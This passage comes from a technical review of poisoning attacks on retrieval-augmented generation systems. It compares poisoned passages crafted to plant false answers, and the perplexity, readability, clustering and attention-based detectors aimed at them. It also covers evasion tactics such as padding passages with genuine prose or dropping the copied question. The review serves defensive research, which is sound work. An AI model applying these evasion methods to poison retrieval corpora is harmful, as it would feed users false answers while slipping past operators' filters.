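GPT-2 calculates the perplexity. The penalty is zero up to a perplexity of 50 and 1.0 at 60, which is as large as the whole range of cosine similarity from 0 to 1. The search also rejects any edited version with a perplexity above 50. That limit is close to 48.6, the 95th percentile for clean Natural Questions passages.

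The retriever and GPT-2 use different vocabularies, so the attack can align their gradients only roughly. It uses this rough alignment to suggest edits, then calculates the exact similarity and perplexity of each resulting text. It changes three positions together because a new noun may need a new verb or adjective. Changing one position at a time lowered top-10 retrieval success from 84.6% to 79.8%.

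Llama-2-7B-Chat then adds a sentence in the style of the passage that contains the false answer. The attacker needs white-box access to the retriever but no access to the model that answers questions.

Qian also ran four earlier attacks with one poisoned passage per question, using Contriever and 361,000 passages from Natural Questions. One of these attacks, GASLITE, also limits perplexity. GPT-4 judged whether each response endorsed the false answer.

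| Attack | Top-10 retrieval success | Answer success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

Clean passages had an average perplexity of 28.4. On the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, SilentRetrieval's passages reached the top ten for 81.3% of queries and changed 54.8% of answers. Their perplexity was 33.1, compared with 30.2 for clean text. GPT-2 was used both to enforce the limit and to measure these perplexities, but the difference was also small on Natural Questions (26.1 compared with 22.7) when measured with Llama-2, which did not guide the token edits.

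Changing the limit shows directly how much predictable wording reduces retrieval success. Lowering the limit from 50 to 30 reduced retrieval success by 8.3 points, and raising it from 50 to 80 increased retrieval success by 3.3 points.

The answer success rates are harder to trust. Zhong and colleagues' passages make no false claim, yet their success rate was 38.4% in Qian's tests, compared with 1% to 3% in Zou and colleagues'. When Qian left out the sentence containing the false answer, SilentRetrieval was still counted as successful for 21.3% of questions. Qian calls these successes incidental, but a passage that never states the answer shouldn't produce it so often. Either the judge counted too many answers as successes or the model gave some of them for other reasons, so the attack itself probably accounts for less than the full 57.5%.

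Adding the false sentence to the unedited passage, which had ranked first, left that passage in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. The edited passage was in the top ten for 84.6% of questions both before and after the addition. Qian explains that the editing prepares the passage for the extra sentence, but no term in the objective rewards such preparation, so the difference is still puzzling.

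Unlike jumbled passages, SilentRetrieval's passages transferred well to other retrieval models, probably because they started as genuine text about the question. On five other models, they reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions. However, retrieval success fell when one passage had to serve more queries, from 76.3% for two related queries to 58.4% for five.

### Recombining words the model considered

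*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes TPARAG, which uses a small open language model to rewrite genuine passages so that they no longer support the right answer. As the model writes, the attack records the other likely tokens at each position. It then tries these tokens in places that hold the same kind of information as the right answer, which for Port Ellery would be dates.

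TPARAG replaces at most 20% of the tokens and discards versions that are not similar enough to the question. It keeps the remaining version that makes the small model least likely to give the right answer, and repeats the process up to five times. The replacements may not read well, because each one was probable after the words the model originally wrote, and some of those words may since have been replaced.

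TPARAG uses the terms "white-box" and "black-box" differently from the HotFlip attacks. Its white-box version uses similarity scores from the target retriever but no gradients. Its black-box version uses another embedding model, Sentence-BERT, in place of the target retriever, although in the main tests it still starts from passages that the target system retrieved.

Its retrieval figures aren't comparable with top-k rates either, because a passage counts as successful if it is more similar to the question than a genuine passage is. By this measure, 66% to 95% of passages succeeded in the black-box version and 84% to 100% in the white-box version.

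The effect on answers is more informative. TPARAG is designed to prevent correct answers rather than produce a particular wrong one, so the table shows how often GPT-4o's answer exactly matched the correct one. Each test used 100 questions and five poisoned passages per question. The ranges cover results from four models used to write the passages.

| Question set | No attack | No retrieval | Black-box TPARAG | White-box TPARAG |
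|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 67% | 45–68% | 50–71% |
| TriviaQA | 97% | 94% | 56–78% | 52–77% |
| PopQA | 92% | 70% | 7–48% | 9–39% |

If an attack only pushed out the useful passages, GPT-4o would have to rely on its own knowledge, as in the "no retrieval" column. On Natural Questions, some versions of TPARAG reduced accuracy no further than this. On the other two datasets, accuracy always fell well below the no-retrieval level, so the poisoned passages were misleading the model. Using the real retriever's scores gave no consistent advantage over using the stand-in's.

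TPARAG's lead over PoisonedRAG is modest. It lowered accuracy further in seven of twelve black-box comparisons. The rerun of PoisonedRAG's white-box version left accuracy on Natural Questions at 83%, about the same as with no attack, although Zou and colleagues had reported a 97% success rate for theirs. This suggests that the rerun did not faithfully reproduce the original attack.

TPARAG's wording also appears to be less predictable than SilentRetrieval's. Li and colleagues report that 40.0% of the black-box version's poisoned passages on Natural Questions had perplexity below the average for the original passages, compared with 48.3% on TriviaQA and 18.2% on PopQA. These figures describe how unusual the wording is, not how many passages a usable filter would let through, because a filter set at that average would also flag a large share of genuine passages.

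## Does low perplexity keep a passage from being detected?

A perplexity filter compares each passage's perplexity with that of clean passages from the same collection. To build one, the operator of a RAG system chooses a language model to calculate perplexity, a sample of clean passages to score, and the share of clean passages the filter may wrongly flag, which determines the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator scores 1,000 genuine passages about Port Ellery. Their average perplexity is 45, and ten of them score above 180. A threshold of 180 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. A poisoned passage with a perplexity of 90 passes easily, even though its score is twice the genuine average. It only has to score lower than the strangest genuine passages, and most large collections contain some very strange text, such as tables, lists of names and broken fragments.

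The perplexity threshold depends on a few unusual passages. BEAST's threshold was the highest perplexity in a sample of real documents, so a single odd document could raise it without limit. Zhang and colleagues used the 99th percentile instead, which is less sensitive to outliers. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, also used the 99th percentile, but took it from the clean passages that a retriever returned for 20 questions. That gave them at most 200 passages, so the two or three with the highest perplexity determined the threshold. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and got 0.3% on average.

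### False alarms in a large collection

A rate of 1% sounds strict, but poisoned passages are extremely rare. The Natural Questions collection has 2,681,468 clean texts, and PoisonedRAG's standard test adds 500 poisoned ones. If the filter catches a share $t$ of the poisoned passages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{500\,t}{500\,t + 2{,}681{,}468\,f}.$$

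With $f$ at 1%, the filter flags about 26,800 clean texts. Even if it catches all 500 poisoned passages, only 1.8% of its flags are correct. Reviewing every flagged text at one minute each would take about 455 hours.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.019%, or one clean text in 5,400. An operator can't set a threshold that strict from a sample of 200 passages, or even 2,000, because the sample would probably contain no text unusual enough to reach it. The stricter threshold would also let more poisoned passages through.

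An operator could delete everything the filter flags without reviewing it. Losing 1% of a collection may be tolerable if the filter reliably removes the poison. But the filter would delete the texts with the least predictable wording, and some of those may be the only source for an unusual fact.

### Checking only the retrieved passages

The alternative is to filter only the top-k retrieved passages. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for each of the 100 target questions, and five of each ten are poisoned. A filter that caught all the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag 500 passages correctly and about five incorrectly, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

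Most users don't ask target questions, though. If one query in 1,000 is a target question, then 1,000 queries retrieve 10,000 passages, of which five are poisoned. The filter flags those five and about 100 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. Detection tests rarely include such a small share of poisoned passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, poisoned passages made up between 9% and 75% of the retrieved candidates, depending on the attack and the collection. A detector's precision would be much higher in such a test than in ordinary use.

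False alarms do less damage at this stage because a wrongly flagged passage stays in the collection, the system can replace it with the next one on the list, and nobody has to review it by hand. Scoring perplexity does add time, about half a second per query when Kumar and Sahaym ran it on a desktop processor without a graphics card. However, a passage's perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so a system could calculate it once during indexing and look it up later.

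### Optimised passages

Passages built entirely from token swaps are the easiest to catch. Zhong and colleagues reported that GPT-2's average log-probability per token separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. This measure is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so both rank texts in the same order from most to least predictable. They tested only ten poisoned passages, all built for Contriever, but later measurements of HotFlip passages, with perplexities in the thousands, also suggest that such passages are easy to detect.

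The same team's second simple defence, a cap on vector length, doesn't depend on wording. A cap of 2.25 reduced the attack's success rate to 7.2%, and a tighter cap of 1.75 almost stopped the attack. Switching to cosine similarity reduced the success rate to zero, but top-20 accuracy for ordinary retrieval fell to 49.8%.

Neither defence works against passages written by prompting a language model. A cap on vector length works only against passages that rank highly because their vectors are long. Zou and colleagues ran their black-box attack on Natural Questions with the dot product and with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The retriever returned the poisoned passages equally often (an F1 of 0.96 with both), and the answer success rate was 97% with the dot product and 99% with cosine similarity. On MS MARCO, the white-box version's F1 fell from 0.94 with the dot product to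 0.76 with cosine similarity, presumably because HotFlip had lengthened some of the vectors.

### Prompt-written passages

*CPA-RAG* compares its own passages with genuine text and with both versions of PoisonedRAG:

| Measure | Genuine text | PoisonedRAG, white-box | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CPA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.19 | 487.77 | 63.21 | 43.01 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 1.54 | 6.25 | 3.17 | 0.59 |
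| Flesch reading ease | 48.31 | 29.41 | 45.96 | 39.46 |

The white-box passages, whose openings come from HotFlip, have about ten times the perplexity of genuine text. The black-box passages, which open with a copy of the question, have about 28% higher perplexity than genuine text. CPA-RAG's passages are slightly more predictable than genuine text and contain fewer errors.

A filter that flags only high perplexity is therefore poorly suited to catching CPA-RAG's passages. A filter could also flag text that is too predictable, but average perplexities of 43 and 49 are so close that the poisoned and genuine passages probably overlap heavily, and the filter would discard many genuine passages along with the poisoned ones.

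The last row gives Flesch reading ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, in which a higher score means easier text. CPA-RAG's passages have the lowest perplexity in the table, but they score as harder to read than genuine text. The paper counts this in the attack's favour, on the view that complex text is better disguised. That is doubtful, since being harder to read than its neighbours could also make a passage stand out. The formula can't detect nonsense either, because it ignores word order.

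### Conflicting results for white-box PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on their own passages and came to a different conclusion. They scored every clean text in the collection and every poisoned passage, and found that any threshold that caught most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the clean texts. The AUROC was only slightly higher for the white-box passages than for the black-box ones, and they concluded that HotFlip's swaps had not substantially affected the text's quality. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the average perplexities, which were 488 for the white-box passages and 63 for the black-box ones.

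A few passages with extreme perplexity could explain this result, but that seems unlikely because HotFlip altered the opening of every white-box passage. Extreme values can greatly raise the average while barely affecting AUROC, which depends on how the passages rank. For example, if 90 passages had a perplexity of 45 and ten had a perplexity of 4,475, the average would be 488, but a filter could catch only the ten.

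Another possibility is that the ordinary prose after the opening hides the jumble. Take an opening of 15 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, followed by 30 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 30. Averaging the log-probabilities over all 45 tokens gives

$$10{,}000^{1/3} \times 30^{2/3} \approx 208.$$

The prose greatly lowers the perplexity, but 208 is still about four times the average for genuine text in the *CPA-RAG* comparison. With these invented numbers, dilution would make the white-box passages harder to detect, but they still wouldn't resemble the black-box ones.

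The most likely explanation is how perplexity was calculated. Zou and colleagues name "cl100k_base" as the model they used, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser from OpenAI's tiktoken library and can't produce a perplexity on its own. They may also have used a language model, or they may have calculated something other than perplexity. The AUROC of 0.23 reported in *ADMIT* raises the same doubt.

Qian's tests with GPT-2 support the higher figure. PoisonedRAG's passages had an average perplexity of 412.6, which fits the white-box version far better than the black-box one. So the white-box passages probably do stand out, and the original test is weak evidence that they don't. The averages don't show how many a filter would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, because that also depends on how much the perplexity of genuine text varies.

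Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure in *GraphRAG under Fire*, so their results have the same problem. They attacked GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model first turns the documents into a graph of entities and the relations between them. Their attack adds texts of about 30 tokens, written by a language model, to the source documents. The AUROC was 0.53 when GPT-4o wrote the texts and 0.68 when a Llama model did. Catching 80% of the Llama texts meant flagging 60% of the clean ones. At that rate, a filter would remove an average of three passages from a clean top five.

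The gap between GPT-4o and Llama would make sense if the stronger model writes more like a person, which is how Liang and colleagues explain it. They expected text from language models to have higher perplexity than human writing. Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they compared human-written passages with a language model's rewrites. The two AUROC figures can't show which is right, because there is so much doubt about what the scores measured.

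### One recipe, four collections

Kumar and Sahaym ran a better-documented test, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. They used the black-box passages that Zou's team released for Natural Questions and placed the target question in front of each one, as the attack's code does. For three other collections, they generated new passages from PoisonedRAG's published template. Each test used 40 questions and ten retrieved passages per question.

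| Collection and poisoned text | Missed at the 99th-percentile threshold | Clean passages flagged | Missed at a false-positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, released passages | 100% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Natural Questions, released passages without the question | 100% | 0.5% | 86.6% |
| Financial, regenerated | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Legal, regenerated | 55.1% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Medical, regenerated | 6.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

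The filter missed every poisoned passage on Natural Questions. This test used a real language model, and it supports Zou and colleagues' practical conclusion for these black-box passages, regardless of what produced their own scores.

The AUROC for the same passages was 0.773, so GPT-2 usually assigned higher perplexity to a poisoned passage than to a clean one. But a threshold that flagged 1% of clean passages caught no poisoned ones, and a threshold that flagged 5% caught only about a fifth of them. An operator who saw only the AUROC might expect the filter to work better than it did at these thresholds.

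The copied question made the passages slightly easier to detect. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.729. This fits with the somewhat raised perplexity of the black-box passages in *CPA-RAG*. Perhaps a question followed by a statement that repeats most of its words is a little unusual. The effect was far too small to make the filter effective.

The medical result was almost the opposite. The filter caught 93.8% of the regenerated passages and flagged no clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. A perplexity filter can therefore still catch a passage that follows a recipe for ordinary prose.

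The clean text and the method of writing the poison both changed between Natural Questions and the medical collection. GPT-4 wrote the released passages. Kumar and Sahaym describe their own as built on "skeletons" with a slot for the answer, which suggests stiffer prose than GPT-4 would write. The medical result may therefore show that formulaic text is easy to catch, and it is weaker evidence about passages that a good language model writes without a template.

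Stiff wording can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the same team also regenerated the financial and legal passages, and the filter missed all of the financial ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the clean text. The medical collection consists of research abstracts, which are fairly uniform prose, so the threshold would be low. Financial reports mix prose with figures and tables, which are hard for a language model to predict, so the threshold would be high and ordinary sentences would pass easily. Kumar and Sahaym also attribute the contrast to the collections and the generators, but results from four collections can't show how much each contributes.

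An attacker can also lower a passage's perplexity without improving the wording of its false statement. Perplexity is averaged over the whole passage, so enough genuine prose can hide a suspicious sentence. When the team padded the medical passages with genuine sentences from the collection, the filter largely stopped working. When they shuffled the words of the padding, it caught every passage again.

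### Predictable text that nobody could read

The evidence so far concerns perplexity, but a text can be predictable without making sense. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference with two detectors. The first was a perplexity filter based on Qwen3-8B, a model that was not involved in writing the passages. The second used GPT-4o to rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2, a cutoff they chose because 97% of MS MARCO documents reach it.

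Both detectors examined passages from BEAST and from adversarial decoding, which also selects for readability. The figures are the shares of poisoned passages that each detector caught:

| Attack | Perplexity filter | GPT-4o readability check |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial decoding | 13.3% | 0.0% |

The perplexity filter missed 60% of BEAST's passages, but the readability check caught most of them. This may be because BEAST constantly repeats brand names, which can keep perplexity low in text that makes little sense.

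The comparison slightly favours the readability check, because it rejects about 3% of clean documents while the perplexity filter is set to reject 1%. A looser perplexity threshold would have caught more poisoned passages. The difference in false-positive rates seems too small to explain a gap of 40 points, but a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same rate.

Zhang's team also tried burstiness, a measure of how much perplexity varies within a text, and found that it caught almost nothing.

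### How many passages?

Zhang and colleagues give the four results as percentages without saying how many passages they tested. The attack on brands used 30 passages, three for each of ten brands. The two perplexity results, 40.0% and 13.3%, could be 12 and 4 of those 30 passages, but they could also be 6 and 2 of 15.

The readability check's 81.8% detection rate on BEAST can't come from 30 passages, because catching 24 would give 80.0% and catching 25 would give 83.3%. The smallest sample that gives 81.8% is 11 passages with nine caught, though 18 of 22 or 27 of 33 would also fit. The check therefore evidently used a different number of passages from the perplexity filter, and perhaps very few.

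If the readability check caught nine of 11 BEAST passages, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 48% to 98%. For adversarial decoding, catching none of 30 passages is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%, and catching none of 11 with a rate of up to about 24%. The difference between the attacks is too large to be chance, even with 11 passages each, but the claim that adversarial decoding escapes the check completely needs a bigger test.

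### Just above the cutoff

The readability ratings give another reason to doubt the zero. Adversarial decoding caps its readability score at 0.05. GPT-4o rated 20 texts with that score, and the average rating was 2.10, barely above the cutoff of 2, with a variance of 0.41.

If GPT-4o gave each text one whole-number rating, only three sets of 20 ratings match both figures:

| Rating of 0 | Rating of 1 | Rating of 2 | Rating of 3 | Rating of 4 |
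|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 |

In every case, between one and three of the 20 texts fall below the cutoff, so the check would reject 5% to 15% of them. If the true rejection rate were 5%, 30 passages would all pass about one time in five, but at 15% this would happen less than one time in 100.

These texts came from general-purpose prompts and were not poisoned passages. The real attack can produce text that scores above the cap, and a passage about a familiar brand may be easier to read than a text on another subject. The reported zero is therefore possible, but the ratings suggest that many of the passages narrowly escaped detection.

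A slightly stricter check might catch most of them. With a cutoff of 3, GPT-4o would reject 15 to 17 of the 20 texts. The attacker could respond by raising the cap, since GPT-4o's average was 2.80 for texts at a score of 0.10 and 3.55 at 0.15. But a stricter readability requirement gives the search less freedom to increase similarity to the target queries, so the passages might rank lower.

GPT-4o rated the texts more harshly than the student volunteers did. The students' average was nearly two points higher for texts with a score of 0.05, and at a score of 0.00 it was 3.32, compared with 1.70 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would therefore reject many texts that people found reasonably easy to read, and it can detect slight awkwardness that a human moderator might ignore. The students knew nothing of any attack and judged only how easy the texts were to read, so their ratings don't show whether people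 would find a poisoned passage suspicious. Each of the brand passages also opened with an instruction to the language model, which a person could find easy to read but still very odd.

The readability check would also produce many false alarms if it were run on a whole corpus. Rejecting 3% of the 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO would remove about 265,000 of them, and the operator would first have to send every text to GPT-4o. Checking only the handful of passages retrieved for a query is much more practical, but it would delay any query whose passages GPT-4o had not already rated.

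## Other simple checks, and what detection tests have measured

A fluent passage can pass a perplexity filter and a readability check but still differ measurably from genuine text. An attacker who writes five passages for one question makes the same false claim in each, and the passages are usually about the same length. In black-box PoisonedRAG, all five also open with the same sentence.

The defences RAGuard, TrustRAG and GMTP look for such traces in the passages themselves. Two others, AV Filter and D-SCAN, look for them in how the passages affect the model that writes the answer, by measuring where its attention goes.

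### The copied question

Kumar and Sahaym's reference detector does little more than look for a copy of the question in the passage. It converts both to lower case, strips the punctuation, and searches for the question as an unbroken string. On the passages Zou's team released for Natural Questions, it caught every poisoned one and flagged 2.5% of the clean ones. In another team's run of PoisonedRAG, the question appeared in all 500 poisoned passages and in none of 9,500 clean ones.

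An attacker can defeat this check by leaving out the question, which made the detector miss 88.2% of the same passages. The detector also flagged 29.8% of the clean passages in a financial collection.

### Repetition and length

*CPA-RAG* reports a repetition rate of 0.16 for genuine text, 0.63 for PoisonedRAG's black-box passages and 0.33 for its own. Working the question into the prose therefore removed about half of the repetition, but the passages were still about twice as repetitive as genuine text, despite having lower perplexity and fewer errors. Some repetition is probably unavoidable, because a short passage that supports one answer to one question has to mention the same names and dates several times.

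A basic duplicate filter is poor at detecting this trace. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text, for each passage and deletes passages whose hashes match, so it misses passages that differ by even a few words. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. With the filter, the system answered 13.2% of the target questions correctly, compared with none without a defence.

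Kumar and Sahaym tested a broader filter that also looks for passages with nearly identical embeddings. It missed 67.8% of the poisoned passages when they opened with the copied question and 98.9% when they didn't, so most of its detections depended on that shared opening.

Passage length helps detect poisoning only in some collections. In the sample of Natural Questions that Kumar and Sahaym used, the middle 90% of clean texts ranged from 8 to 195 words, so a poisoned passage of 36 words was not unusual. In their medical collection, the abstracts were fairly similar in length, and the poisoned passages were much shorter, at about 42 words. A detector that only counted words caught all the poisoned passages in that collection and flagged no clean ones.

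### Comparing the two halves of a passage

RAGuard, the defence that Cheng and colleagues propose, retrieves 15 passages instead of five, so that genuine ones can replace any it removes. It then splits each passage $R$ into two halves, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and calculates $f$, the logarithm of perplexity, for each half. It uses three scores:

$$\mathrm{PD} = f(R_1) - f(R_2), \qquad \mathrm{PM} = \max(f(R_1), f(R_2)), \qquad \mathrm{TS} = \mathrm{sim}(q, R).$$

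RAGuard removes a passage if the difference between the halves (PD) is unusually high or low, if the less predictable half (PM) is unusually hard to predict, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question (TS). A score counts as unusual if it falls in the most extreme 2.5%, at the relevant end, of the scores for 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection. The rule applies four of these 2.5% cutoffs, so it could flag up to 10% of clean passages.

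Splitting the passage counteracts dilution, where ordinary prose hides a jumbled opening. The 45-token example in the previous section had an overall perplexity of about 208. When it is split in the middle, the first half has a perplexity of about 1,440 and the second half 30, which makes the anomaly far more obvious.

The reported miss rates against PoisonedRAG were 3.8% on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. Keeping the similarity test but measuring perplexity over the whole passage raised them to 19.0%, 42.4% and 26.4%.

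These results are weaker evidence about fluent passages than they seem. Cheng and colleagues concentrate on white-box attacks, and white-box PoisonedRAG passages start with the kind of jumbled text that a comparison of halves should catch. They also tested rewritten passages on the same three question sets, where RAGuard missed 4.8% to 6.7% of those that GPT-4 had reworded and 0.8% to 2.3% of those that people had rewritten. But it is unclear whether the rewritten passages still contained the question.

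The false-positive rates also seem inconsistent. RAGuard removes a passage if any one of its tests flags it, so the full method can't flag fewer clean passages than a version that uses only some of the tests. Yet the paper reports a false-positive rate of 2.8% for the full method on Natural Questions and 40.0% for a version that uses only PD and TS. The same contradiction appears on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. Unless the versions ran on different texts or with different thresholds, at least some of these figures must be wrong.

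The similarity threshold has another problem. As the paper describes it, the threshold comes from random texts, mostly unrelated to the question. The 15 passages closest to a question, out of 2.7 million, would almost always score above 97.5% of random texts, so RAGuard would remove nearly everything it retrieved. The team presumably did something different from what the paper describes. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard, they took the thresholds from clean passages that the retriever had returned, which avoids the problem but may not match the original code.

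### Looking for clusters

TrustRAG looks for retrieved passages that are suspiciously similar to each other. It groups passages with k-means and compares them using cosine similarity and ROUGE, a measure of shared word sequences. Because this check relies on similarity between passages, it can work even when the text is perfectly fluent, but there is no cluster to find if an attacker adds only one passage per question.

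In two outside tests, TrustRAG removed most of PoisonedRAG's passages, but the share of clean text it removed differed widely. Cheng and colleagues report a miss rate of 5.9% on Natural Questions and a false-positive rate of 55.2%. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage on sets of five poisoned and five genuine passages. It removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages and 12.2% of the genuine ones. The teams used different sets of passages, which could explain much of the difference.

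A high removal rate also doesn't guarantee a useful result. When Kumar and Sahaym gave TrustRAG only Contriever's top five passages, all five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the poisoned passages, but it left no passages for 84 questions, so the language model would have had to answer them without retrieved text.

Padding the poisoned passages can also defeat the clustering. On the medical collection, TrustRAG's first stage missed none of them before padding. After Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words from clean text, it missed 82.7%, probably because the padding made the passages less alike.

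### Testing the words that matter most to the retriever

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) uses the retriever's gradient to find the tokens that contribute most to a passage's similarity to the question. It then hides those tokens and uses a language model to compute how probable each one is in its position. A low probability suggests that an attacker chose the token to increase the similarity.

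In a passage about Port Ellery, the most influential tokens might include "lighthouse" and "opened". Both are easy to predict in a normal sentence about a lighthouse, whereas a stray word fragment between "the old" and "opens at nine" is hard to predict. GMTP should therefore detect token-optimised passages much better than passages written by prompting a language model.

GMTP's own evaluation can't settle that. According to Kumar and Sahaym, who did not run GMTP themselves, the evaluation covered white-box PoisonedRAG, Phantom and adversarial decoding, with 200 target questions. All three attacks use a search to choose at least some tokens, and the list doesn't include PoisonedRAG's black-box passages.

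### Measuring the effect on the model

As a language model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the tokens before it. These weights are a rough guide to which parts of the input influence the output. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, argue that if one poisoned passage among ten determines the answer, the model must be relying on it far more than on the others, and that this should be visible in the weights. They use attention only as an approximate signal and do not claim it measures cause and effect.

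Their AV Filter (short for attention-variance filter) adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage. It can count all of a passage's tokens or only the five or ten that receive the most attention. It then converts the totals into percentage shares:

$$\text{share}(z_t) = 100 \times \frac{A(z_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} A(z_i)},$$

where $A(z_t)$ is the total for passage $z_t$. If the variance of the shares is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and calculates the shares again. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be poisoned.

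The threshold is 26.2, which is one standard deviation above the average variance in a sample of clean results. Ten passages with equal shares have a variance of zero. If one passage has 20% and the other nine split the rest evenly, the variance is about 11, and the filter removes nothing. If one passage has 30%, the variance is about 44, and the filter removes that passage.

In the main tests, one of ten retrieved passages was poisoned. The results below are for GPT-4o and PoisonedRAG's text. Since GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, the team used those of the open model Mistral-7B instead. The ranges cover the three ways of counting tokens.

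| Measure | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer success, no filter | 26.6% | 5.2% |
| Answer success, AV Filter | 9.2–11.0% | 1.6–3.8% |
| Accuracy without an attack, no filter | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy without an attack, AV Filter | 61.6–63.0% | 55.0–57.8% |

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the filter stopped more than half of the attacks that succeeded without it. On Natural Questions, it lowered the answer success rate by at most 3.6 points, and it reduced accuracy by 3.4 to 6.2 points when there was no attack. In a system where few queries are under attack, that loss of accuracy outweighs the protection.

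The loss of accuracy fits the method's assumptions that poisoned passages are a minority and that at least two genuine passages support the right answer. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, it may attract most of the attention, and the filter may remove it. The method also isn't designed for PoisonedRAG's standard test, in which poisoned passages can fill the entire top five. Choudhary and colleagues tested attacks tailored to the filter, which succeeded up to 35% of the time but took up to 10,000 seconds per question and required full access to the model.

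D-SCAN, from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, also measures concentrated attention, but it tries to detect whether an answer was produced from poisoned documents. For each document, it divides the total attention by the document's length. After converting the results into shares $w_k$ that add up to 1, it calculates their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log w_k.$$

Entropy is highest when the model spreads its attention evenly. With five documents and equal shares, $H$ is about 1.61. If two documents get 0.35 each and the other three get 0.10 each, $H$ falls to about 1.43. D-SCAN trains a linear classifier on entropy and other attention measures from clean and poisoned examples.

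Ren and colleagues replaced two of five retrieved documents with PoisonedRAG text. When the model wrote ten answers per question, D-SCAN's AUROC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on Musique, which all contain questions that require several facts. With one answer per question, as in normal use, it was 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. The paper does not report a false-positive rate at a threshold, so these figures don't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

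The team also found that the model assigned higher probabilities to its own words when it answered from poisoned documents. Looking for answers with low probabilities would therefore be a poor way to detect these attacks.

### What 21 evaluations used as poison

Each of these results depends on the poisoned text in the test. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint from October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym examined the papers, code and data behind 21 published evaluations of defences. They found that:

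- 8 verifiably used poisoned passages that contained the target question.
- 5 used passages without the question but with another obvious trace, such as unusual length or a statement repeated up to ten times.
- 2 used neither, relying on optimised tokens or a rewritten version of a genuine passage.
- 6 did not publish enough for anyone to tell.

They also count 12 evaluations that give no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. Their table marks ten of the 21 with a plain "no" and three as borderline, including one defence that isn't a detector. The count therefore depends on how one treats those three.

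The survey includes all five of the defences described above:

| Defence | What it measures | What it reads | Poison in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Predictability of each half, similarity to the question | Wording | Unclear whether it contained the question |
| TrustRAG | Similarity between passages | Wording | Contained the question |
| GMTP | Predictability of the most influential tokens | Wording | Optimised tokens |
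| AV Filter | Variance of attention across passages | Effect on the model | False statement repeated twice |
| D-SCAN | Concentration of attention | Effect on the model | Longer than the clean documents |

In D-SCAN's tests, every clean document had 100 words and the poisoned ones had between 119 and 162. Word count alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than any of D-SCAN's own results. This doesn't prove that D-SCAN relied on length, but length does affect its scores because D-SCAN divides attention by document length, and a trained classifier can use a difference in either direction. The repetition in AV Filter's tests raises a similar doubt, since a model might give more attention to an answer that appears twice.

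Kumar and Sahaym suggest checking a set of poisoned passages before running any detector on it. They calculate the share of passages that contain the question and the share whose length falls within the middle 90% of clean-text lengths. If every passage contains the question, or if the lengths fall outside that range, near-perfect detection is not evidence that a defence can recognise anything other than these features.

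### Deleting the copied question

The preprint's main experiment tests how much the copied question contributes. As in their perplexity test, Kumar and Sahaym used PoisonedRAG's released Natural Questions passages, first with the question in front and then without it, and changed nothing else. Their retriever, MiniLM, returned ten candidates from a collection of 24,295 texts.

After the deletion, 93% of the poisoned passages still reached the top ten for their question, compared with 99% before. In each pair of results below, the first is with the question and the second is without it.

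| Defence | Miss rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% | 0.953 / 0.758 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% / 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% | – |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% | – |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 1.5% / 11.8% | 1.0% / 1.4% | 1.000 / 0.990 |

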